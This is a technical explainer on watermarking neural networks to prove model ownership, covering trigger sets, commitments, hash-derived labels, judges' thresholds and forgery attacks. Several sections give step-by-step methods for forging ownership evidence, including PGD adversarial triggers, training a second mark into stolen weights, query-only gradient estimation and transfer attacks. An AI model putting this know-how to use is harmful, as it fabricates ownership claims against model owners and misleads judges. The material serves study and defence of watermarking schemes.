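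A registrar may also need to do more than record a date. *Preventing Watermark Forging Attacks in a MLaaS Environment* (Lounici, Njeh and colleagues, 2021) considers an online marketplace where developers register models together with encrypted trigger sets. The marketplace can run a model on the triggers and see its answers, but not the triggers themselves. It hears claims only against models registered after the accuser's. A dishonest developer can exploit this by registering ordinary pictures with their correct labels, mixed with random data, as triggers, because every good model registered later will match many of those labels.

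Their remedy is to keep an unmarked baseline model and compare it with the newcomer's model. Suppose the two agree on 20% of random inputs but on 40% of the submitted triggers. The triggers are then too easy for an unmarked model, so the marketplace refuses the registration. The check relies on any two models agreeing about equally often on random inputs, and Lounici and colleagues describe a further attack for cases where they don't.

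### Proving ownership more than once

Running Verify requires giving the judge the secret marking key, and anyone who learns that key can retrain a stolen model to give other answers to the triggers. Adi and colleagues don't consider this a drawback in an ownership dispute, since a trusted judge will keep the key private. But even an honest judge has to send the triggers to the suspect's API, where the suspect can record every query. *Knowledge-Free Black-Box Watermark and Ownership Proof for Image Classification Neural Networks* (2022) also describes having to submit the trigger set as an extra security risk.

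One solution is to train several trigger sets into the model and reveal a different one in each dispute. Too many trigger sets reduce the model's accuracy, so the owner has a limited number of proofs.

Choi and colleagues get several proofs from one secret by making the triggers a chain. The owner picks a secret key K and applies a one-way function F repeatedly, with each result serving as a noise-like picture:

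B_L = F(K), and B_{i−1} = F(B_i)

To reveal part of the chain, the owner can, for example, give a judge B₂₀, from which the judge can compute B₁₉ down to B₁. Nobody can compute B₂₁ from B₂₀, so the rest of the chain stays secret for later disputes. The labels come from the owner's digital signature, for which Choi and colleagues suggest something like a hash of the owner's name. They write the signature as a number in base C, where C is the number of classes, and use each digit as the label of one trigger.

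A chain also makes forgery harder. A forger can alter a noise picture until the model gives the right label, but the altered picture is no longer the hash of its neighbour in the chain, so the forger can only try one key after another and hope that enough labels match.

How long a forgery takes depends on the labels. For a chain of 100 triggers on CIFAR-10, Choi and colleagues accept 14 matches as proof and put the chance of guessing that many at about 2 in a trillion. But their network assigns nearly all noise inputs to one class, so the number of matches is roughly the number of times that class appears among the labels. By a binomial calculation, about one in eight random lists of 100 labels contains a given class at least 14 times. A forger who can try a few spellings of a company name will soon find such a list, and almost any key will then produce enough matches. The chain therefore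 can't replace registration unless the judge requires many more matches.

### Proof without disclosure

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone convince others that a statement is true without revealing why. The owner would prove that they can open the public commitments and that the model gives the triggers their committed labels, without showing the triggers.

Checking that the labels are wrong is the hard part, because a person has to look at the pictures. Adi and colleagues get round this by sacrificing part of the trigger set. The owner makes 4n triggers instead of n, commits to all of them and hashes the commitments. The bits of the hash decide which triggers the owner must reveal, about half of them, so the owner can't choose to reveal only the wrongly labelled ones. Anyone can inspect the revealed triggers. Each correctly labelled picture has a 1/2 chance of being revealed, so hiding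 more than n of them among the unrevealed triggers is almost impossible. At least half of the roughly 2n remaining triggers therefore almost certainly have wrong labels.

The owner then gives a zero-knowledge proof about the triggers that are still secret. Both sides write out the check as a circuit, a fixed sequence of elementary logical steps. The circuit outputs 1 only if the hidden triggers open their commitments and the model gives nearly all of them the assigned labels. The owner can repeat this proof in any number of disputes.

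Adi and colleagues left a version efficient enough for practical use as an open problem. *ZKROWNN* (2023) was the first complete system for proving in zero knowledge that a network contains a watermark. According to *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025), ZKROWNN's proofs are about 128 bytes long, and anyone can check one in under a second.

For a judge with only black-box access, getting the suspect model's weights is a bigger obstacle than speed, because the proof's circuit has to contain the model. If the suspect offers only an API, the judge has to reveal the triggers to the suspect by sending them as queries. Zero-knowledge proofs are most useful when the disputed model is public or a court can order the suspect to hand it over.

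### Labels computed from the pictures

Registration helps only owners who register before a dispute. In the current version of *Purification-Agnostic Proxy Learning for Agentic Copyright Watermarking against Adversarial Evidence Forgery*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a protocol they call self-authenticating because it needs no earlier registration of the watermark or the owner's identity. The owner obtains a labelling function from the verifier, uses it to label a set of pictures, and fine-tunes the model on the labelled pictures. In a dispute, the judge recomputes the labels from the submitted pictures and rejects the evidence if the submitted labels differ, however well the model's outputs match them.

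Bao and colleagues suggest a hash function for this purpose, but their description could fit two designs. They first say the function can be anything that maps one picture to a class label. They then describe a hash that maps "a set of image samples" to one long binary sequence, which the owner cuts into pieces and converts into labels. When discussing forgery, they describe altering pictures until "their hash values" match the model's predictions, which again suggests a separate hash for each picture.

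The choice between these designs decides whether the protocol works. Kallas and Furon had already analysed both. Bao and colleagues used a set of 1,000 pictures with ten classes in their experiment. They don't estimate how much work it would take to forge a set of that size, but Kallas and Furon's reasoning makes this easy to estimate.

If the owner hashes each picture alone, the forger can take a photograph of a cat and alter it until the model classifies it as "truck". The hash of the altered picture gives the label "truck" one time in ten. Otherwise, the forger changes one pixel by the smallest possible step, which almost never affects the model's output but gives a new hash and therefore a new label. On average the forger needs about ten variants per picture, or 10,000 for the whole set, and a laptop can compute that many hashes in about a second. Most of the computation goes into the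 adversarial attacks. At about 100 optimisation steps per picture, they take roughly as much computation as running the model 200,000 times, which is still a small amount.

The forger may not need adversarial examples. If the judge forgets to check that the labels are wrong, the forger can take a picture of a cat and change pixels, keeping it recognizable as a cat, until its hash gives the label "cat".

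Suppose the owner computes one hash over the whole set of pictures and derives all 1,000 labels from it. Changing a single pixel then redraws every label, so the forger can no longer finish one picture and move on to the next. Each label has a 1/10 chance of matching, so the chance that all 1,000 match in any one trial is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

Kallas and Furon write the expected work W for s triggers as

- each picture hashed alone: W = s(2t·ω_F + c·ω_H)
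- one hash over the whole set: W = s(2t·ω_F + 2^R·ω_H)

Here ω_F is the computation needed to run the model once, ω_H the computation needed for a hash, t the number of optimisation steps and c the number of classes. A set of random labels would match as well as the submitted ones with probability 2^−R, so a higher R means a rarer result. As the trigger set grows, the forger's work grows only in proportion with separate hashes, but exponentially with a joint hash.

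A judge won't demand a perfect match, because genuine watermarks also fail to match some triggers. This tolerance hardly helps a forger when there are 1,000 triggers. The chance of matching at least half of them is below 10⁻²²¹ per trial, and the chance of matching at least a fifth is below 10⁻¹⁹. Small sets are less safe. If the owner has 40 triggers and the judge accepts 20 matches, a forger needs about five billion trials, which an ordinary computer can run. Requiring 33 matches, the number a marked model achieved in one of Kallas and Furon's tests, would raise that to about 2⁸⁶ trials.

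The forgery experiment by Bao and colleagues, in which nearly all the forged pictures passed an undefended check, makes sense only if the owner hashes each picture separately. They assume an attacker with enough time and resources to "break 1000 images". That is a modest assumption when the hashes are separate, but no amount of time would be enough to break a joint hash. An owner who uses a joint hash therefore stops this forgery before the judge purifies anything.

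The hash must also change whenever any bit of its input changes. DAWN computes its false answers with a keyed function that ignores small changes to a picture, because a thief could otherwise spot the false answers by sending near-identical queries. When Liu and colleagues attacked it, over 88% of their adversarial examples kept the value from which DAWN computes the label. A forger can therefore compute the label first and then alter the picture so that a model outputs that label.

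The idea also works for models that produce images. *Black-Box Watermark Method Based on Vision Reasoning* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme called WaViR, in which the owner cuts a picture into strips of 32 pixels, replaces each strip with its keyed SHA-256 hash, and trains the model to turn the original picture into the hashed one. A forger would need to find a picture that an existing model already turns into something very close to the picture's own hash. WaViR reduced the output quality of a network that removes rain from photographs, lowering a standard measure of fidelity from 34.7 to 31.4 decibels.

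### Registration or self-authentication

Registration requires a trustworthy record of dates from before the dispute. The record keeper never has to see the triggers, but Liu and colleagues still call this a strong assumption because it adds another trusted party or a blockchain. The self-authentication protocol of Bao and colleagues can also require a register, although it seems to avoid one. The owner has to apply to the verifier for a labelling function before marking the model. The application is a formality if everyone gets the same public function, but if each owner gets a different one, the verifier has to keep a register of who received which.

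A date shows when the accuser had the evidence but not how they made it, so a cheat can register adversarial examples as easily as an honest owner can register a watermark. A joint hash protects better against this because the labels have to come from the hash of the finished pictures. Even if a cheat prepares transferable adversarial examples years in advance, an independent model would match those labels only by chance.

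Self-authentication can't establish whose mark came first. A thief with the stolen weights can follow the same protocol by choosing new pictures, computing their labels and fine-tuning the model on them. The judge then has two valid but undated sets of evidence. Adi and colleagues tried something similar by training a second set of 100 images into a marked model. When they fine-tuned it further, the original mark survived and the match rate on the new one fell sharply. A judge could use this difference to tell which mark is older, but that requires access to the weights, and comparing two time-stamps is much easier.

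A joint hash also requires the judge to have every picture in its exact original form. If the owner loses one or saves it again in another format, nobody can recompute any of the labels. Separate commitments let the owner reveal a few trigger pictures and keep the rest secret. With a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until one is left, the owner can derive the labels from the final hash. Changing any picture then still redraws all the labels, but the owner can reveal one picture and prove that it belongs to the set. The judge must choose which pictures to see, because otherwise a forger with 1,000 random labels could show only the hundred or so that match by luck.

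The two methods work well together, and an owner who still has time should use both. The owner hashes the pictures together with their own name, computes all the labels from that one hash, and time-stamps a commitment to it before releasing the model. This adds almost no work, and the watermark need not reduce accuracy much. When Kallas and Furon trained a CIFAR-10 model to give random labels to 40 to 128 ordinary pictures, its accuracy fell by at most 0.66 percentage points.

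## Querying the suspect model and setting the threshold

To test an ownership claim, the judge runs the registered trigger set on the suspect's model and decides whether chance could explain the matches. If the owner drew the labels at random, the judge can calculate the probability of getting that many matches by chance almost exactly, and a few dozen queries are usually enough to decide.

### The judge's steps

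Liu and colleagues found that the schemes they surveyed all fit roughly the same procedure. The judge chooses the threshold before any claim arrives and uses the same one for everybody. A dispute then goes like this:

1. The accuser hands over the trigger pictures, their labels, the random strings and their own model. The judge checks that these open the commitment, and that the commitment is older than any the suspect has made.
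2. A person looks at each picture and checks that its assigned label is wrong.
3. The judge runs the accuser's model on the triggers and checks that its match rate is above the threshold.
4. The judge sends the same triggers to the suspect's API and records the answers.
5. The judge works out the suspect's match rate and compares it with the threshold.

For T triggers t₁ to t_T with assigned labels a₁ to a_T, the match rate of a model f is

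match rate = (1/T) · Σᵢ 1[f(tᵢ) = aᵢ and aᵢ is wrong for tᵢ]

where the bracket counts as 1 if both conditions hold and as 0 otherwise. The judge finds that the suspect model is derived only if the claim passes every check.

In the version by Adi and colleagues, the whole claim fails if even one trigger has a correct label. Under the formula above, a correctly labelled trigger only counts as a miss, which is more lenient on an owner who made an honest mistake and still gives a cheat no credit for easy pictures. Some schemes, such as the one by Zhu and colleagues that uses generated pictures, use correct labels on purpose. For those, the judge has to check instead that ordinary models get the pictures wrong.

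The third step stops people from bringing claims with triggers unrelated to their own model. For *DAWN*, the judge must instead check that the accuser's model does not give the assigned labels, because the API gives the false answers and the model behind it is unmarked.

Liu and colleagues point out that the suspect need not know about the test. The judge should use an ordinary customer account and mix the triggers with normal pictures, because a thief who recognises the triggers can filter them out. The judge can also use the normal pictures to check whether the suspect model does its job at all, which is necessary when all the triggers share one label.

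*DAWN* also lets the suspect appeal. The suspect gives the judge the original model in confidence, and the judge checks that it answers the triggers exactly as the API did. The judge then hashes the model and looks up the hash in the public record. If the suspect published that hash before the accuser published theirs, the suspect's model is the original.

### What the API returns

The procedure works with an API that returns only a label, but the judge can learn more from each query if the API also returns probabilities. *ArmSSL* (2026), a watermark for encoders (networks that turn pictures into features for other developers to build on), tests pairs of pictures, each a clean picture and a copy with the mark added. A paired t-test, a standard test for before-and-after measurements, shows whether the suspect model is more confident on the clean pictures by more than a set margin. Because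 each picture is compared with its own marked copy, a model that is unsure about everything won't be mistaken for a stolen one. The margin matters because an independent model may also lose some confidence on altered pictures.

A thief can add noise to the probabilities. This works less well than one might expect against TOPMark, the scheme that compares the average probability of two secret groups of classes. If the thief adds independent noise of variance σ² to the score of each class, the noise in the difference between the two averages has variance

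σ² · (1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the groups. With 100 classes split evenly, that is σ²/25. With ten classes it is 0.4σ², so the thief has an easier time. Hu and colleagues tried several kinds of noise on both CIFAR datasets, and none hid much of the mark before it ruined the model's accuracy.

Query limits are rarely a serious problem. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* uses only 20 fingerprints for each protected language model, and the owner can draw a different 20 from a larger pool for each test. With 20 triggers and ten classes, an independent model would reach 11 matches less than once in a million tries. If the judge can send only part of the trigger set, they should fix the number of triggers beforehand and choose them at random. An accuser who selects the triggers could leave out the ones likely to fail. A judge who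 keeps querying until the count looks high enough will wrongly identify more independent models as copies than the calculation predicts.

An API may shrink or recompress input pictures for harmless reasons, and a thief may blur them on purpose. In *SoK*, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) found that blurring pictures, or passing them through a network that compresses and rebuilds them, could defeat the abstract-image watermark on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. Many other marks survived such treatment with a lower match rate. The judge can process the triggers in the same way and run them on the accuser's model to see how many matches to expect. This doesn't affect the commitment, because the judge hashes the accuser's original files and the API receives only copies.

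### How many triggers are enough

Suppose there are L classes and an independent model matches each trigger with chance 1/L. Let M be its number of matches out of T. On average M/T is 1/L. The judge tolerates a share e of misses, so the model fails the test only if M/T reaches 1 − e. For that to happen by luck, the match rate has to exceed its average by

d = 1 − e − 1/L

Hoeffding's inequality limits how often this can happen when the matches are independent of each other:

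P(M/T ≥ 1/L + d) ≤ exp(−2Td²)

If the judge wants this chance to be at most 2⁻ⁿ, they set exp(−2Td²) ≤ 2⁻ⁿ and take logarithms, which gives

T ≥ n ln 2 / (2(1 − e − 1/L)²)

With ten classes, 10% tolerated misses and n = 128, the numerator is 88.7 and the denominator is 2 × 0.8² = 1.28, so the owner needs 70 triggers.

Adi and colleagues start from the same inequality but print the result as

|T| > n · ln 2 / (1/|L| + ε − 1)

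where ε is the share of misses. This can't be right. In the example, the denominator is −0.8, so the trigger set would need more than −111 pictures and an empty one would do. The denominator is negative whenever the judge asks for more matches than guessing would produce, which any sensible judge does. Changing the sign doesn't fully repair the formula, because the term should also be squared and doubled. With only the sign changed, it gives 111 triggers in the example, which is more than enough. But for a judge who accepts a match rate of 30%, it gives 444, and the chance of a false match is then about 2⁻¹⁰⁴ instead of 2⁻¹²⁸. *DAWN* contains a similar slip. It puts the upper limit on tolerated misses at (1 − m)/m for m classes, which is also negative, and must mean (m − 1)/m.

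Hoeffding's inequality is convenient but cautious. A computer can just as easily add up the exact binomial probabilities:

P(M ≥ m) = Σ_{j=m}^{T} C(T, j) · (1/L)^j · (1 − 1/L)^{T−j}

Here C(T, j) is the number of ways to choose j triggers out of T. For 70 triggers with at most 7 misses, the exact chance is about 2⁻¹⁸⁰, far below the target. Fifty triggers with at most 5 misses already meet it.

The difference between Hoeffding's limit and the exact probability is larger when the judge accepts fewer matches. If a model gets 30 matches out of 100 with ten classes, where guessing would give 10 on average, d is 0.2 and Hoeffding's limit is exp(−8), or about 1 in 3,000. The exact probability is 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, or about 1 in 41 million. A judge who relied on the inequality might treat this evidence as only suggestive, even though it is very unlikely to be due to luck.

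More classes make each match stronger evidence. With 100 classes and 10% tolerated misses, 23 triggers are enough to keep the chance that an unrelated model passes below 2⁻¹²⁸. *DAWN* gives an example with 256 classes and 70 triggers where only 14 triggers have to match, so a copy can miss 80% of them, and the chance is still below 2⁻⁶⁴. Schemes like TOPMark read a single bit from each trigger, which allows only two possible answers. By Hoeffding's inequality, such a scheme needs 278 triggers where a ten-class scheme needs 70.

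Cryptographers habitually use an error chance of 2⁻¹²⁸. One in a million could be enough for a judge who hears one honest claim against one suspect, but few claims are that simple. An owner who tests 1,000 competing services with a 1% error rate should expect about ten false alarms. A cheat can also register thousands of random trigger sets and later reveal only those that happen to match the suspect model best. Adding triggers takes the owner little effort, so it makes sense to choose a threshold strict enough to account for both problems.

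### When the chance really is 1/L

Neural networks don't spread their predictions evenly across classes, as the tests by Choi and colleagues showed, but drawing the trigger labels at random keeps this bias from changing the chance of a match. A model that outputs "bird" for every trigger matches only when the owner happened to draw "bird", which is one time in ten.

*Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* bases its test on this argument and checks it with 36,000 trials on each of four datasets. The trials ran sets of 50 triggers on unmarked models and on models marked with someone else's key. With ten classes, the owner needs 11 matches to keep the false positive rate below 1%, and 14 to keep it below 0.1%. On handwritten digits, 0.925% of the trials reached 11 matches, close to the 0.935% predicted by the binomial formula.

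Choi and colleagues tried to set a better threshold by deriving it from how a particular model answers random inputs, and arrived at 14 matches in 100. To estimate the chance of classes that never came up, they kept drawing random inputs until one appeared, which took another 11.5 million inputs on average for CIFAR-100. But their calculation fixes the average number of matches at ten, which is right for this model only if the class it predicts most often appears about ten times among the owner's labels. This is why an unmarked model reaches 14 matches so easily, and the simple formula would have given a better threshold.

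The binomial formula fails when all the triggers share one label. Lukas and colleagues ran 100 trigger sets per scheme on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 models and set each threshold so that an unmarked model would exceed it 5% of the time. For abstract images with random labels, the threshold was 15.0%, almost exactly what the formula predicts. For photographs with an added noise pattern and one shared label, it was 48.7%. A model that puts one of these noisy photographs in the target class will probably put many of the others there too, so 100 triggers amount to far fewer than 100 independent tests. On ImageNet, the threshold for the same scheme was only 2.3%, so a judge can't reuse a threshold from one dataset on another.

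This weakens Yang and colleagues' argument for DeepTracer, the scheme with collages of four classes. They apply the binomial formula to 2,000 triggers, ten classes and a threshold of 20%, and get a chance of about 10⁻⁴⁰ that an unmarked model passes. But the collages all look alike and carry the same label, so the real chance could be much higher. Frontier stitching has a different problem, because its labels are correct and unmarked models get many of them right. Lukas and colleagues put its threshold at 53.3%.

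For such schemes the judge has to measure how often independent models match, and a small sample can't support a tiny error rate. Hu and colleagues used 20 unmarked models, which is enough to set a threshold that wrongly flags about one in 20 but far too few to establish an error rate of one in a million. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), which verifies language models, found no false positives in its calibration tests but still uses an upper bound on their probability instead of zero. A common rule of thumb is that if an event never occurs in N independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/N. A judge who sees no false match in 300 answers should therefore allow for a rate of 1%. Language models complicate the measurement because many sample their answers at random and can respond differently to the same question.

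### Three rules for the threshold

The judge can't set the threshold by arithmetic alone, because it also depends on how much of the mark a stolen copy keeps. Liu and colleagues describe three rules for setting it that use both independent models and copies of a marked model. To apply them, the judge first trains a marked model with its own trigger set, as an owner would. The judge then trains independent models for the same task, makes copies of the marked model, and runs the triggers on all of these models.

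The table gives the thresholds Liu and colleagues measured for Adi and colleagues' scheme on CIFAR-10. The fourth column gives the binomial probability that an independent model exceeds the threshold on 100 randomly labeled triggers.

| Rule | How the judge sets the threshold | Threshold | Chance that an independent model exceeds it | Error it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Highest match rate among independent models | 10% | 42% | Condemning the innocent |
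| Mixed | Midway between the other two | 29% | 1 in 41 million | Neither strongly |
| Extracted | Lowest match rate among copies | 48% | 5 × 10⁻²³ | Clearing thieves |

The independent rule is useless here because its threshold of ten matches in 100 is what guessing produces on average, so the judge would accuse nearly half of all innocent developers. A handful of reference models happened to score no higher than that on one trigger set, but the next innocent model may easily exceed it.

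The extracted rule sets the threshold too high, at 48%. Liu and colleagues made their copies by fine-tuning the marked model on its own answers, so these copies resemble the original more closely than most. A thief who trains a new network on the API's answers will usually get fewer matches and may escape detection. Raising the threshold from 29% to 48% gains almost nothing, because a threshold of 29% already rules out luck.

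Liu and colleagues consider the mixed rule the most sensible in practice, and it works well for this scheme, but its use of the midpoint is arbitrary. If the labels are random, a judge can instead choose an acceptable chance of a false match and calculate the threshold from the binomial formula. This gives the lowest threshold that keeps false matches within the chosen rate, and so the hardest one for a thief to evade. The copies are still worth making, because they show whether enough of the mark survives to reach that threshold.

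Sometimes no threshold can separate independent models from copies. On a dataset of faces, Liu and colleagues measured an independent threshold of 3.7% and an extracted threshold of 2.0% for EWE, the scheme that entangles triggers with ordinary pictures. This means at least one independent model matched more triggers than one of the copies did. Owners should compare the two thresholds before releasing a model, while they can still choose another watermark.

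### Triggers chosen without regard to the suspect

Every probability above assumes that the accuser chose the triggers and labels without regard to the suspect model. The unmarked CIFAR-10 classifier of Adi and colleagues gets 658 of the 10,000 standard test pictures wrong. An accuser with access to its API could keep 100 of those mistakes, label each picture with the classifier's wrong answer, and train their own model to give the same answers. Every label would be wrong, both models would match all 100, and the binomial formula would give a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of a perfect score by luck, even though the accuser had copied the labels from the classifier.

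*DAWN* warns of a similar trick, in which the accuser finds inputs that their own model and the suspect's classify differently, then submits the suspect's answers as a watermark. The accuser can't do this if they must have committed to the watermark before the suspect's model existed, but they can still commit to adversarial examples that transfer to future models. Liu and colleagues used such examples to make innocent CIFAR-10 models score well above even the 48% threshold.

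## Forging evidence for a model that already exists

A thief who faces an ownership claim can respond with a counterclaim, and a dishonest company can claim a competitor's model. Either way, the forger needs a trigger set that fits a model somebody else trained. *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (2020) describes three ways to get one. The forger can recover the owner's triggers and present them as their own, train a new watermark into a stolen copy, or find inputs that behave like a watermark although nobody trained them into the model. Adversarial examples make such inputs easy to find, and this kind of forgery is the hardest to detect because it doesn't change the model.

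### Recovering the owner's triggers

A forger may learn the triggers from an earlier dispute, because the judge saw them and the suspect's API received them as queries. Triggers such as stamped logos and ComMark's compressed pictures are also easy to work out, but abstract pictures with random labels are not.

Recovered triggers are useful to a forger only if nothing ties them to the real owner. If the owner's commitment includes their name, the forger can't open it under a different name, and any new commitment will have a later date. The judge will also notice that both sides submitted the same pictures with the same labels, which means one side must have copied the other.

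### Training a second mark into a stolen copy

A thief who has the weights can train a new trigger set into the model, just as an owner would. Adi and colleagues call this ownership piracy. To test it, they trained in a new mark for as many passes as the original, then fine-tuned every layer. In one version, they replaced the output layer with random weights before fine-tuning. The new mark faded, while the original's match rate rose.

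This is reassuring about the original mark, but it wouldn't stop a thief, who has no reason to fine-tune the model after adding their own mark. The judge would then receive a model that gives the expected outputs on both trigger sets. Lee, Song and colleagues (2021) tested 11 watermarking schemes in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* and found all of them vulnerable to ownership piracy.

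Two tests from 2025 seem more encouraging for owners. In the test of DeepTracer, Yang and colleagues assumed that a rival has the owner's training pictures and uses 20% of them to implant a mark and the other 80% as queries to extract the owner's model. On CIFAR-10, the resulting copy matched 95.15% of the owner's triggers and 9.79% of the rival's. The figures were 100% and 0.89% on CIFAR-100, and 100% and 11.16% on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Guessing would match about as many of the rival's triggers, so almost nothing of the rival's mark remained.

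The order of the steps probably explains this. In the similar test for ComMark, Yang and colleagues state that the rival first implants a mark, a coloured square in the bottom right corner, and then trains the network on the owner's answers, which erases the rival's mark. A competent rival would extract the model first and implant the mark afterwards, so that no further training would erase it. Adi and colleagues got a match rate of 100% when they marked a finished model, so there is little reason to think the rival's mark would fail. The tests show that the owner's mark survives extraction, but not that a rival can't add one.

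A judge can still expose an added mark by asking each side for earlier versions of the model, since only the owner has one with a single mark. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) considers a thief who subtracts their own mark from the stolen weights and presents the result as the unmarked original. That version still contains the owner's mark, and the thief can't produce one without it. The paper's scheme stores its mark in the weights, but the same comparison works for any mark a thief trains into a stolen copy.

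### Crafting triggers for an unchanged model

A forger who uses adversarial examples doesn't have to train anything. With access to the weights, the forger can proceed like this:

1. Choose some pictures, such as photographs or abstract images.
2. Draw a wrong label for each picture at random.
3. Change each picture slightly, over many small steps, until the model gives the chosen label.
4. Discard the failures and submit the rest as a trigger set.

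The usual method for the third step is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from the original picture, x₀ = x, and repeats the update

x_{k+1} = Π( x_k − α · sign(∇ₓL(f(x_k), t)) )

Here t is the chosen label, and the loss L is low when the model f is confident in that label. The update uses the gradient ∇ₓL to move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that should lower the loss. If a pixel is then further from its original value than the perturbation budget ε allows, the projection Π moves it back to that limit. Π also keeps every value within the normal colour range.

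Le Merrer and colleagues' frontier stitching takes one step of size ε. PGD takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time, because the best direction changes as the picture changes. With α at 2/255 and ε at 8/255, for example, a pixel can reach its limit in four steps, and the later steps correct any pixels that moved in the wrong direction.

Bao and colleagues used PGD to forge 1,000 triggers under each of two budgets. One let every colour value change by up to 8/255. The other limited the length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) to 0.5. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so a change of length 0.5 spread evenly moves each value by only about 2.3/255. With either budget, nearly all the forgeries passed when the judge took no precautions.

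### Why such small changes are enough

A simple linear model shows how changes this small can alter the answer. Suppose a picture has 1,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and the model computes a score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀ + b

It answers "cat" if the score is positive and "truck" if it is negative. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and one photograph of a cat has a score of 0.2. That is the photograph's margin, the amount the score has to fall before the answer changes.

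The forger lowers each pixel with a positive weight by δ and raises each pixel with a negative weight by δ. Every one of these changes lowers the score by 0.01δ, so together they lower it by

1,000 × 0.01 × δ = 10δ

The score reaches zero when 10δ = 0.2, so δ = 0.02. On the usual colour scale this is about 5/255, which is hard to see. Any slightly larger change makes the model answer "truck". A budget of 8/255 would lower the score by 0.31, well over the 0.2 needed to reach the boundary.

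Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because most of the changes cancel out. If the forger moved each pixel up or down by 0.02 at random, the score would typically change by about √1,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.006, or 3% of the margin. So a model can classify grainy photographs correctly and still misclassify a picture with equally small changes that a forger has calculated.

More pixels make the forger's work easier. With the same weights and margin but 3,072 colour values, δ falls to 0.0065, which is less than 2/255. Real networks are often roughly linear close to any one picture, though not overall. PGD relies on this, treating the network as linear for one small step at a time.

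### What the forgery costs

Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, forged triggers for a CIFAR-10 network that they had marked with Adi and colleagues' method. They assigned random labels to randomly selected pictures and added noise, scaled by 0.04 to make it invisible. They then adjusted only the noise, keeping the network's weights fixed. The network gave the assigned label for every forged trigger, as it did for every genuine one, and the forged pictures looked almost the same as the originals.

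The forgery took about 100 seconds, or 5% of the time needed to train the network, and required no training data. Random labels, which Adi and colleagues had hoped would prevent such attacks, don't hinder a forger who makes new triggers and chooses their labels.

The method takes little computation because the forger adjusts the pictures and leaves the network unchanged. Each CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values to adjust, while ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. Making 100 triggers with 100 steps each takes 10,000 gradient calculations, compared with 3 million for training the network for 60 passes through 50,000 photographs.

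Forging the evidence doesn't change the model's weights, so its accuracy stays exactly the same. Bao and colleagues contrast this with pruning a model or embedding another mark, which may take extra data and computing power and make the model less accurate.

Fan and colleagues' results suggest that a judge with access to the weights couldn't expose forged triggers by fine-tuning the model, even though the newer mark faded in the piracy test. In both of their fine-tuning tests, the forged triggers survived slightly better than the genuine ones. When they fine-tuned their network for CIFAR-100, the match rate fell from 100% to 27.8% for the forged triggers and 25.0% for the genuine ones. After fine-tuning for Caltech-101, it was 46.8% for the forged triggers and 43.6% for the genuine ones.

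Watermarks in a model's weights were no safer from forgery. Fan and colleagues forged a 256-bit watermark in about 50 seconds by searching for a secret key that would extract a string of their choice from the existing weights. The string was still fully readable after fine-tuning. A court therefore could not rule out this kind of forgery by ordering the weights to be handed over.

Fan and colleagues also offer a proof that forgery is always possible if a model's accuracy doesn't depend on the trigger set. The forger keeps the weights fixed, so the accuracy can't change, and minimises the difference between the model's answers and the assigned labels. This proves that a forger can always run the search, but not that it will find enough matches under every rule a judge might impose. For instance, if the labels must come from a joint hash of all the pictures, PGD has no fixed target.

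Their own remedy is a "passport", a secret input to special layers of the network. The network performs well with the right passport and badly with a forged one, which ties the evidence to the model's accuracy. But those layers are inside the network, so a judge who can only send pictures to an API can't test a passport.

Forgers can also make one pattern that works on many pictures. *SSL-WM* (2022), a watermarking scheme for encoders, was tested against a forger who uses gradient descent to make a universal adversarial patch, a small image that has the same effect on almost any picture that contains it. The patch therefore resembles an owner's stamped logo. The proposed defence requires the trigger pattern to be a hash of the owner's details and a key. After optimising a patch, the forger would have to find meaningful details and a key that hash to exactly that patch, which is computationally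 hard.

### Forging with queries alone

A thief usually has the weights, but a company that wants to claim a competitor's model may only have access to its API. If the API returns probabilities, the forger can estimate the gradient. They choose a random direction u, move the picture a small distance σ forwards and backwards along it, and compare the losses:

g ≈ u · [L(f(x + σu), t) − L(f(x − σu), t)] / (2σ)

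A single estimate is very rough, so the forger averages several and uses the result in the PGD update. With 50 directions per step and 100 steps, one trigger takes 10,000 queries and a set of 100 triggers takes a million. Testing every colour value of a CIFAR-10 picture separately would take 6,144 queries per step instead of 100.

If the API returns only labels, the forger can start with a picture that the API already labels "truck" and gradually blend it into the photograph of a cat, undoing any change that alters the label. The process ends when the picture looks like the cat but is still labeled "truck". NIST gives a figure of fewer than 1,000 queries for recent attacks, so a set of 100 triggers would take fewer than 100,000. Forcing a label chosen beforehand usually takes more queries.

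Sending so many similar queries could attract attention, but the forger may not need them. A competitor probably has its own model for the same task, so it can run PGD on that model and send only the finished pictures to the API. If one picture in ten also works on the target model, 1,000 queries produce 100 triggers. The forger can show the judge only those 100 and discard the rest.

The competitor then has to train the 100 triggers into its own model, so that this model also passes the judge's test.

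### Forged watermarks on datasets

Owners of public datasets face a similar problem. An owner can stamp a pattern on some of the pictures and give them all one target label before publishing the dataset. A model trained on the data learns to give that label whenever the pattern appears, and the owner can test for this through an API. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Forging the Unforgeable* that the developer of such a model can respond with a pattern of their own.

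The accused developer finds the marked pictures in the published dataset by looking for unusual high frequencies. On CIFAR-10, this correctly sorted pictures into marked and unmarked 90.2% of the time when the watermark was a simple patch of pixels, and at least 99.1% of the time for the other five kinds of watermark. The developer runs the marked pictures through their own model to learn the target label, and trains a clean model on the rest of the data. They then train a small generator to turn random noise into a new pattern. The accused model should respond to the new pattern as it does to the original one, and the clean model should respond to neither.

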